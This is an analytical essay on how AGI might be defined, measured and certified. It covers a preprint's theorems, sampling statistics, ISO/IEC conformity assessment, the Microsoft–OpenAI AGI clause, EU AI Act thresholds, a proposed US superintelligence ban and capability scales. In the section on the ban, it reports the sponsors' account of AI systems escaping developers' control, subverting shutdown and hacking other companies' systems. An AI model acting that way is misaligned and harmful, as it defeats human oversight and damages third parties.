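Here A is the agent and T is a family of tasks. Q is the task distribution and f is the agent's score on each task, both as in Dhar and colleagues' definition of generality. B is a budget that limits resources such as computing time and tool use. On this view, "Astra is AGI" is incomplete, like "Lyon is north of", because it doesn't specify the tasks, their distribution, the scoring or the budget.

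The agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning to new tasks, robustness and obedience to constraints. Breadth requires that

P(f(t) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for tasks drawn from Q. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of tasks. The preprint leaves these thresholds open. At least one of its conditions is questionable: access to tools must raise the agent's average score by a fixed amount, so an agent that already had a perfect score without tools could not count as AGI.

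The preprint concludes that claims of AGI without a specified distribution are undefined rather than false. Specifying a distribution is useful advice, but a claim can have meaning without one. When someone calls a friend a good cook without specifying a distribution of dishes, other people understand from context roughly what the claim covers. Context helps less with Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, because the term has several rival definitions.

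### Averages over all tasks, and the worst task

The argument that no agent can be general under every distribution draws on the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. These theorems show that all learning algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem has the same weight. Suppose a program has seen the bits 0101 and must predict the next one. If every continuation is equally common, a program that predicts the pattern will continue is right half the time, and so is one that predicts it will break.

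The no-free-lunch theorems average performance equally over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Few real tasks are like this, because the world contains regularities that a learner can use. Legg and Hutter's weights avoid the problem by favouring simple environments. The theorems therefore support the claim that generality depends on the distribution of tasks, but they do not show that an agent cannot be general under a realistic distribution.

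The preprint adds a theorem about a finite set of tasks. If someone may choose any distribution, the agent's lowest possible average equals its score on its worst task:

min over Q of E[f(t)] = min over t of f(t)

A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score it includes, and putting all the weight on the worst task makes the two equal, so the worst-case average is the lowest score. For example, an agent that scores 1 on 99 tasks and 0 on the hundredth has a worst-case average of 0.

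The preprint's conclusion that no threshold for average performance can define AGI across all distributions does not follow from this. An agent that scored at least 0.8 on every task would average at least 0.8 under every distribution. The theorem shows that a claim about every distribution is a claim about the agent's worst task. This standard is meaningful but severe, and almost every person would fail it on a varied set of tasks.

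Another theorem concerns robustness. Under the preprint's definition, an agent is robust if, for every permitted change to the tasks, its score falls by more than a margin ε on at most a share δ of tasks. According to the theorem, an agent is not robust if any permitted change lowers its score by more than ε on any share of tasks above zero. The proof relies on the step 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only if δ is zero. If δ is 5% and a change lowers the agent's score by more than ε on 2% of tasks, the agent still satisfies the definition. Replacing "above zero" with "above δ" makes the theorem true, but it then only repeats the definition.

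The preprint also argues that an agent can lose its status as AGI through arbitrarily small changes in Q, but its theorem requires a change larger than δ. If δ is 5% and the agent currently fails no tasks, it loses its status only if more than 5% of the weight moves to tasks that it would fail. Only an agent already very close to the threshold could lose its status through a tiny change.

A further theorem limits the expected gap between an agent's average on n practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same distribution. The expected gap is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the agent has kept about the particular practice tasks. If I is 0.5 and n is 100, the expected gap is at most 0.1. The formula supports the conclusion that practice results are a good guide to performance on new tasks from the same distribution when I is small. The preprint states the opposite,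 that a small I makes practice results poor evidence of broad transfer.

### What a finite record can settle

Evaluators can observe only a finite number of tasks. The preprint claims that no rule for reaching a verdict from such a record can be reliable under every distribution. It asserts that for any rule and any number of tasks, there are two distributions, one under which the agent is AGI and one under which it is not, where the rule's chances of reaching the right verdict add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

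The published proof does not establish this. It begins with a distribution that can consist entirely of tasks on which the agent succeeds, then moves slightly more than δ of the probability to a task on which it fails. If δ is 5%, a sample of 100 tasks from the new distribution has an over 99% chance of including that task. An evaluator who rejects the agent whenever the task appears will therefore nearly always be right for both distributions, and the two probabilities of a correct decision add up to almost 2.

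A different pair of distributions nearly restores the theorem. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of tasks under one distribution and on 5.001% under the other. It satisfies the breadth condition only under the first, but samples from the two look almost identical. The probabilities of a correct verdict under each distribution then add up to at most 1 + nη, where n is the number of tasks sampled and η is the difference between the failure rates. For 1,000 tasks, this limit is 1.01.

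The repaired theorem describes a real limit, but that limit applies to any sharp threshold. No fixed number of tosses can reliably show whether a coin lands heads exactly half the time or very slightly more often. Testers can deal with this by leaving a gap between a clear pass and a clear failure. For example, they could aim for a correct verdict only when the true failure rate is below 3% or above 5%, and accept either verdict in between. A sample of about 1,000 random tasks would then keep the probability of each kind of mistake near 5%.

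### Whether a program could decide

The preprint's most sweeping claim is that no computer program could correctly decide, for every agent, whether that agent is AGI. This claim relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, not on its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

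The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a program D can always tell whether an agent is AGI.
2. Take any program X, and build an agent that first runs X. If X ever finishes, the agent then behaves exactly like some system that is AGI.
3. If X never finishes, the agent never does anything, so it is not AGI.
4. D can therefore tell whether X finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every X, so D cannot exist.

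The argument depends on letting the agent run forever, but the preprint applies the theorem to agents with a limited budget. If an agent has one hour for a task, an evaluator can wait an hour. An agent that is still running X by then has failed, whatever X might have done later. With a finite number of time-limited tasks, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on each one and calculate whether it meets every threshold. If the agent makes random choices, the evaluator could work through all possible sequences of choices.

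An exact verdict is harder to reach when the family of tasks is infinite, but a good approximation is still possible. An evaluator who can calculate the probability of each task can test the agent on a finite set that has almost all the probability. This gives the agent's success rate to any desired precision, although the evaluator may be unable to decide whether the agent passes if its rate is exactly at the threshold.

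Evaluators cannot in practice run the agent on every task. Language models read text in small units called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible 1,000-token inputs. Evaluators have to rely on samples because of the number of tasks, not because of Rice's theorem.

The preprint also concludes that AI systems cannot certify their own generality, and that any self-improvement plan that depends on such certification is therefore ill-posed. Its proof, which uses Rice's theorem, does not support these conclusions for systems with limited resources. There may be other good reasons to distrust a system's assessment of itself.

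### What a certifier can still do

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every agent. A certifier can instead return "shown" or "not shown", with "not shown" leaving the question open. Such a certifier is sound if it never returns "shown" when the claim is false. Some compilers already work this way, rejecting any program that might use a number where text is required, including a few that would have run correctly. A certifier that always returned "not shown" would be sound but useless, so a sound certifier's value depends on how many qualifying systems it can approve.

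Evaluators can also accept a small, known risk of error and use statistics. They first fix the distribution, the scoring rule and the budget, then draw tasks at random. If the system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

A system that fails 1% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 random tasks without failing. If a system does complete 299 without failing, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. To support a failure rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995 tasks without a failure. If the system fails once, they need 473 tasks, with no further failures, to support the 1% claim.

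"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence. If a developer submits 20 different systems, each with a failure rate of 1%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will complete 299 tasks without failing. Evaluators therefore need to know how many systems the developer tried, and to draw new tasks for each one.

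The result also applies only to the distribution from which the evaluators drew the tasks. Suppose a system handles ordinary requests perfectly but fails in every emergency, and emergencies make up 0.5% of the tasks. Its failure rate is 0.5%, which is below 1%, so a pass would be correct. It has about a 22% chance of completing 299 tasks without meeting an emergency. If a hospital then uses the system where 30% of requests are emergencies, it will fail on 30% of all requests.

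Evaluators could use the same method to support a claim of AGI if they had a distribution that represented the full range of tasks people can do. They can calculate how many tasks to draw, but mathematics doesn't determine how often a legal question should appear compared with a request to comfort a child.

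## What a certificate requires, and the contracts and laws that come closest to one

An evaluator can use statistics to decide how many tasks to draw. A certificate also requires someone with no stake in the result to decide whether the evidence is enough and put that decision in writing. Makers of ordinary products have relied on such certificates for decades, so the procedure is well understood. Much of it is missing for AGI, and people who wrote contracts and laws that required a yes-or-no decision about AI had to work without it.

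The vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), by ISO and IEC, the two organizations behind most international technical standards. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements. Attestation is the "issue of a statement, based on a decision", that someone has demonstrated this. Certification is attestation by a third party, which must be independent of the object's provider and have no interest in the object as a user. If the provider issues the statement, it is a "declaration" rather than a certification.

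Neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang made even a declaration in this sense, because a declaration also needs specified requirements and a decision that the evidence meets them. Huang could not have issued a certificate in any case, because ISO/IEC treat investors in the object being assessed as part of the provider's side, and his company, Nvidia, is an investor in OpenAI.

### From a bicycle helmet to AGI

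Suppose a manufacturer wants a certificate for a new bicycle helmet. A typical scheme has these steps:

1. Requirement. Under the European standard EN 1078, a laboratory puts a metal head in the helmet and drops it onto a flat steel anvil at 5.42 metres per second, about the speed of a 1.5-metre fall. The head's deceleration must not exceed 250 times gravity.
2. Object. The manufacturer identifies the model, its sizes and its materials, and supplies samples.
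3. Testing. The laboratory follows the procedure and records the results.
4. Review and decision. The certification body checks that the tests were suitable and sufficient, then decides whether they demonstrate that the helmet meets the requirement.
5. Attestation. The body issues a certificate that names the helmet and the standard.
6. Surveillance and expiry. The body later takes more helmets from the factory or from shops and tests them again. The certificate lapses after a fixed period unless the body renews it.

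The helmet's certificate covers only the stated requirement, not whether the helmet would save a cyclist hit by a lorry. It is useful because engineers have good reason to connect the drop test with real falls.

An AGI certificate would also need a requirement. *A Definition of AGI* requires 100% on its ten abilities, and Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage require eight of their ten tasks. There is no agreement on any of the candidates, but certification does not strictly need it. ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", so a certifier could already adopt the AGI Score from *A Definition of AGI*. The certificate would then be a sound statement about a system's AGI Score. It would be informative about general intelligence only if the score had construct validity, which issuing a certificate cannot establish.

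ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft, lists 25 properties of AI systems that a scheme might assess, from accuracy to verifiability. The list is open-ended, but it includes neither intelligence nor generality. According to a drafters' comment in the document, if nobody can express a property as specified requirements, "conformity assessment will not be possible".

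The object of certification is harder to define for an AI system than for a helmet. The ISO/IEC draft calls for a "clear and unambiguous identification" of the system, including its intended use and the stages of its life that the assessment covers. Intended use is hard to specify for a general-purpose system. The certificate would also have to name the harness and the reasoning setting, since Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on both. Unlike a helmet, an AI product can change after a customer buys it, because the developer can change the model or its memory features without changing the product's name. A certificate for one exact configuration would be accurate, but it might describe something that customers could no longer buy. The drafters planned a chapter on patches and updates, and debated whether assessment should happen once or continuously.

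Testing is the most developed step. Evaluators already have exams, games, work tasks and a statistical method for drawing conclusions from samples. But they haven't agreed on what distribution of tasks to sample from, and they would need a large supply of secret tasks to retest systems after each update.

The body that makes the decision needs to be competent as well as independent. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that OpenAI did not control could still be partial if its staff owned OpenAI shares. For ordinary products, an accreditation body checks certifiers' competence and impartiality. Nobody accredits certifiers of AGI, and it is hard to see how anyone could without knowing what the certifiers should check. ARC Prize has expertise in running its own games, but they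 are only one test. The public institutes that evaluate AI models do not offer their results as certificates.

The undecidability theorem does not prevent certification, because in ISO/IEC's vocabulary a certifier may also decide that nobody has shown that the object meets the requirements.

Surveillance means repeating the assessment to keep the certificate valid. A commercial model would need a new test after every significant update, and probably also whenever test tasks leaked. Expiry would matter more than it does for helmets. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so a certificate valid for several years would far outlast the product.

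### What today's AI certificates attest

A company can already obtain an ISO certificate for how it manages AI. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which, as ANSI's *What Is the AI Singularity?* explains, sets requirements for an organization's AI management system. Such a system consists of the organization's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor does not measure how capable the company's models are, so the result depends on the company's procedures, whether its model is weak or the most capable in the world.

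ISO publishes the standard but does not issue the certificates. Separate certification bodies audit companies against the standard and issue them. OIML's *International Standards on AI* describes another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, as addressing the bodies that certify organizations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems. OIML is the international organization for legal metrology, the regulation of measurements such as those made by shop scales and fuel pumps. An advertisement that a model is "ISO certified" therefore omits who issued the certificate and the fact that it covers the company, not the model.

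Some drafters of the AI framework in 2024 thought even this certificate gave too little assurance. They argued that a company with a management system sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so it may settle for less than outsiders would accept. They preferred to certify the AI system as a product. Others wanted a "joint certification" covering both the management system and the product. Neither proposal concerned general intelligence. The framework, now numbered ISO/IEC 42007, was still a draft in autumn 2026, with comments open until 3 November. It will advise people who design certification schemes but will not be a scheme itself.

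No standards body appears to have a project for certifying AGI. OIML's list, dated October 2026, includes none, but the list is selective, so one could exist elsewhere. ANSI, the American member of ISO, writes that AGI has no universally accepted definition and that no standard specifically addresses the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses people and improves itself.

ISO/IEC 22989, the ISO/IEC standard for AI vocabulary, defines AGI as a type of system that handles a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance. Many current models arguably qualify. Yet ANSI classes large language models as narrow AI, built for specific tasks, in the same post that recommends this vocabulary. That classification is badly out of date, but the contradiction also shows that the definition settles little when nobody has specified what "broad" and "satisfactory" mean.

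### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

A contract that sets different terms before and after AGI needs a way to decide whether AGI has been reached, even if scientists do not have one. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it got rights only to pre-AGI technology. The contract became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Its definition of AGI, quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), is nearly the same as the one in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's published rules, quoted in Fortune (2024), left the board to determine when the company had attained AGI.

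The party that stood to gain from declaring AGI could therefore declare it. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company agreed to it because it was so far behind in AI in 2019. OpenAI executives later reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would have been weak evidence about performance on "most economically valuable work", because programming is a small part of that work.

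OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that, under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Futurism describes a profit threshold called "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could "also" declare, so it is unclear whether the financial test replaced the board's judgement or supplemented it.

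The reported condition was the ability to generate $100 billion in profits, not profits already earned, so someone would have had to judge a forecast, even though the figure looks objective. Profit is also a poor guide to generality. A company might earn $100 billion from one very popular narrow product, and a generally intelligent system might earn little if five competitors sold similar systems.

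In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until then, Fortune (2025) reports, OpenAI alone could decide, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it might do so prematurely. The panel's verdict would have had large consequences:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts that share at about 20%.
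- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. The companies then changed their agreement again. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's remark in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything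 in a contract supports this inference.

Another contract may still depend on AGI. Amazon has committed to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI, and GeekWire reports that a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to pay within five business days. The public filing redacts the definition of that event, and commentators have speculated that it is AGI. GeekWire takes Altman's comment that OpenAI is not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that the event is not AGI. The comment is weak evidence because it is about deals that end when AGI is reached, not payments that AGI would trigger.

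### Whether the panel would have certified AGI

If OpenAI had declared AGI while the panel's role was in force, the panel's agreement would probably not have been certification in ISO/IEC's sense, though many people would have concluded that independent experts had certified AGI.

The announcement called the panel independent, but that did not establish that it was a third party. OpenAI was the provider, and Microsoft was a customer that also held about 27% of OpenAI, so neither could act as a third party. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them and how they would decide. TechRadar was right that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally, but under ISO/IEC's definitions, an outside body's work still counts as the provider's own if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.

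The panel also lacked a precise requirement, at least in public. ISO/IEC define verification as confirming a claim through objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled. If the requirement was to outperform people at most economically valuable work, the panel would have had to decide what that meant. Reuters lists some of the difficulties: which people the comparison covers, whether anyone can measure performance before a system is in use, and what many jobs are worth. A helmet certifier knows the permitted deceleration before the helmet arrives, whereas the panel would have had to settle these questions while evaluating the system, knowing which company would gain from each answer.

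This resembles arbitration, in which a neutral person settles a dispute between parties who have agreed to accept the result. It is even closer to what lawyers call expert determination. For example, when a partner leaves a business, the contract may let an accountant set the price of the partner's share. The accountant's figure binds the partners, but a bank does not have to rely on it when lending. A contract only needs a result that its parties have agreed to accept, so a verdict from the panel could likewise have ended OpenAI's revenue payments without giving anyone else a reason to believe that AGI existed.

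The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. That objection is overstated if the panel was really independent, but OpenAI did control the timing, because the panel's role began only after OpenAI made a declaration. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. A certifier could not accept such a requirement, because the developer would choose the standard after seeing the result.

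### How European law avoids the question

Lawmakers can often regulate AI without deciding whether any of it is AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act prescribes no test of significant generality, but a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, suggests that a model has it if developers trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data and it has at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

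The European Commission switched to a different indicator in its July 2025 guidelines. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. A model that exceeds the threshold but can only transcribe speech, for example, is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow thing.

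This is a far lower standard than most definitions of AGI. A small language model that can summarize an article and translate a menu may well meet it. The Act's use of "generality" therefore does not show that the law recognizes any model as generally intelligent.

The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk". The main criterion is "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators therefore compare models with other models and need no human baseline, but the standard rises whenever the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

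A developer can estimate this figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens takes just over 10^25, so the presumption applies. Nobody has to run a benchmark, choose a harness or recruit human participants to determine this.

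But computation is only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of it, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it. A better harness can also improve what a system does without adding to its training computation. The Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk and can amend the threshold itself. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risks.

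The Act also provides for a code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025. Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations until European harmonized standards are available. Those who do not follow it must show compliance in another adequate way. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets fines. Following the code therefore has legal benefits, but it is not a certificate. Under the code's own text, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Only a harmonized standard would give a provider a legal presumption of conformity, and only for the obligations it covered. Even then, the presumption would concern duties such as documentation and risk management, not how intelligent the model was.

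The Act does use conformity assessment, including certificates that expire, for certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people from their faces. Lawmakers could write requirements for those uses without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

### A ban that depends on a definition

A proposed American law would make it much harder to avoid judging general ability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. They unveiled the bill on 23 September, and it has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

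*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

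Because the summary uses the word "match", its wording would ban a system exactly as capable as a person. Most writers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and AI that matches people across many tasks is roughly what they call AGI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the banned systems "surpass human intelligence". Cappelletti, whose news agency received the bill before its release, writes that it covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Under either of these descriptions, a system that only equals a person would be legal.

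The bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison, so people would need to know which systems it covers. "Match or exceed" does not specify which humans, which tasks or how broad a range. American courts can strike down a criminal law that forces ordinary people to guess what it forbids. The phrase about easy modification raises a further problem, because a harness could count as a modification. If a case rested on a harness like the agent system that NVIDIA built around Claude Opus 5 for ARC-AGI-3, a prosecutor would have to show that the change was easy and that it affected abilities well beyond the games.

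A ban would also reverse the companies' incentives. While the Microsoft clause was in force, OpenAI could gain financially by declaring AGI. Under the bill, Brockman's "I do think we're there" would be close to an admission of breaking the law. Developers would have good reason to avoid tests that compared their models with people, or to choose tests on which the models did badly. A regulator could not rely on companies' announcements that they had or had not built AGI.

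The other half of the definition can't be tested directly, since nobody can safely let a system try to disempower humanity. The sponsors therefore also name dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, existing AI already has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement describes recent cases in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and hacked into other companies' systems. Sanders and Casar could reply that these cases are why they want a law. Under their summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a model with one of them might be repairable.

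Testers can check for these traits much more easily than for superintelligence, for example by ordering a system to shut down and seeing what happens. The list makes sense as a list of dangers, but it would be a poor test for superintelligence. A simple computer worm that restarts itself and spreads to other machines subverts shutdown and attacks without permission, though it has no general intelligence. A very capable system that always obeyed its operators might show neither trait.

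### What a proxy gains and loses

A proxy is something people measure because they cannot measure what they care about. Other industries turned to proxies after expensive disputes. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. Early contracts were vague, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Later contracts relied more on triggers that anyone could observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie payments to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

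A proxy lets the parties agree on whether the trigger has occurred, but it can diverge from what it represents, which insurers call basis risk. For example, a storm may flood a city while the wind speed at the gauge stays below the bond's threshold, so the insurer pays for the damage and receives nothing from the bond. Drug approval is a better proxy because an expert agency examines evidence about the drug itself. No such agency exists for AGI, so a contract cannot use an agency's decision as its trigger.

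The April 2026 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI uses the simplest proxy, a fixed date at the end of 2030. The date is easy to verify but has no connection with AI's abilities. If OpenAI builds an undisputed AGI in 2028, it will still owe the agreed payments, up to the cap. The companies evidently preferred this to arguing about the definition, which is reasonable because they needed predictable payments more than they needed to know whether AGI had arrived.

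Legislators cannot always make that choice, because the danger they want to prevent may depend on what a system can do. They can still make the proxy more precise when the consequences are more severe. A rough threshold is tolerable when crossing it leads to a notification and a chance to object, as with the European computation threshold. A mistake then causes some unnecessary paperwork, or leaves a model with too little scrutiny until the Commission designates it. A threshold that rough is much harder to defend when crossing it can lead to 20 years in prison.

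It also matters who can change the definition or threshold. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a public institution's capacity to contest, certify and revise the technological categories it adopts from others. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the computation threshold, but it must do so publicly, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote their definition of AGI in a private contract, and the public learned its terms mainly through press reports and a lawsuit.

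## Capability scales and what they say about themselves

If a definition of AGI has a single threshold, somebody has to decide yes or no. Capability scales divide that decision into smaller ones, one for each level. A minister who hears that AI has reached level 3 out of 5 in language seems to know more than one who hears only whether AGI has arrived, but how much more depends on what level 3 stands for.

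### What a level is

Each level on an ordinal scale is a description with a place in a ranking. Doctors use such a scale to stage cancer. Stage 3 is more advanced than stage 2, but the step between them need not be as large as the step from stage 1 to stage 2, and neither step can be measured in a unit like a metre or a degree.

Because the level numbers show only order, any other increasing numbers would serve equally well, which makes averages unreliable. Suppose system A reaches level 3 in both language and vision, while system B reaches level 2 in language and level 5 in vision. A averages 3 and B averages 3.5, so B seems to be ahead. If the five levels were renumbered 1, 4, 8, 9 and 10, with the same order and descriptions, A would average 8 and B would average 7, reversing the ranking although neither system had changed.

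A rating of level 3 on a five-level scale supports only the claim that the system fits the description of level 3 and does not yet fit that of level 4. It does not show how far the system is from level 5. The system is not 60% of the way there, and the last two steps could take one year or thirty.

### The driving levels

The best-known scale of this kind is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. It sorts driving features into six levels according to how the driving is divided between the person and the system. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the driver supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving but may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system can bring the car to safety by itself, but works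 only in certain conditions, such as within one city centre. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

J3016 states that it does not "impose requirements" on driving automation systems and should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". One of its headings describes levels as "Assigned, Rather than Measured". The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and nobody has to test how well the car drives. The levels describe the roles that people and machines are supposed to have, so a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver.

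Another heading calls the levels "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal", which means that they sort features into categories without ranking them, as blood groups do. A slow Level 4 shuttle that drives itself around one city centre needs less human involvement than a Level 2 motorway feature, but the motorway feature works on far more roads, across a whole continent. The levels do not indicate which is more useful or which crashes less. A single car can also have features at several levels, from cruise control to automatic parking.

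However, SAE numbered these categories from 0 to 5, named them from "No Driving Automation" to "Full Driving Automation", and described its contribution as a "step-wise progression through the levels". Readers understandably take this as a ranking with the best cars at the top. SAE explained the 2021 revision partly as a response to "frequently misunderstood concepts". *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (CleanTechnica, 2021) reported that one aim was to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous, although J3016 lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" among its deprecated terms.

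### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

AI researchers borrowed the idea in 2023. In their original abstract, the Google DeepMind team behind the Levels of AGI hoped that their framework would be useful in the same way as the driving levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify systems by performance and by generality. A system is either narrow, if it handles one kind of task, or general, if it handles a wide range. Above "No AI", there are five levels of performance:

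1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
4. Exceptional, which the team called "Virtuoso" until a revision in 2025: at least at the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

These levels are grades of quality, unlike SAE's. The steps are unequal, with 40 percentile points between Competent and Expert but nine between Expert and Exceptional. Morris and colleagues also expect that a system's progress may speed up once it can learn new skills.

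"Levels of AGI" describes its ratings of AI systems as estimates. It rates AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as a narrow Expert because the program draws better than most people, though it sometimes gives hands the wrong number of fingers. In practice DALL-E 2 may be only Competent, because most users find it hard to write prompts that bring out its best work. The level therefore depends partly on who is using the system.

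Morris and colleagues are most cautious about testing. They propose no benchmark, and leave open which tasks to include, whether any should be compulsory, and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, because people are inconsistent too. But they also write that a system can be assumed to have a level "for practical purposes" if it passes the majority of the benchmark. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the majority standard but not the stricter one, so two testers could cite the paper to support different conclusions about its level.

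Since nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do, Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They consider it easier to deny a system a level than to grant one, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. ARC Prize similarly considers a low score stronger evidence than a high one.

The paper also shows how easily experts can mistake the driving levels for grades of skill. It suggests that a Level 5 self-driving vehicle "would likely be a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI", that is, Exceptional or Superhuman. But SAE defines Level 5 as the ability to drive without human help wherever a typically skilled driver could. A car that drove as well as that driver would be Competent on DeepMind's scale. The prediction may still be right, because the public might not accept Level 5 cars unless they were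 much safer than typical drivers, but it doesn't follow from the SAE definition.

### Profiles measured against people

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included three of the 2023 authors proposed a way to do some of the missing measurement. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

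Testers would give a system many secret tasks for each faculty, and an independent third party would audit both the tasks and the results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Percentiles are more precise than named levels, but the steps between them are not equal steps in ability either. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are. Moving from the 89th to the 99th takes about 1.1 standard deviations, more than four times as much.

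A system above the median on each of ten faculties may also outperform far fewer than half of people on all ten at once. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system can match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But if people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about 9% of people are below the median on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty would then outperform only that 9% on all of them.

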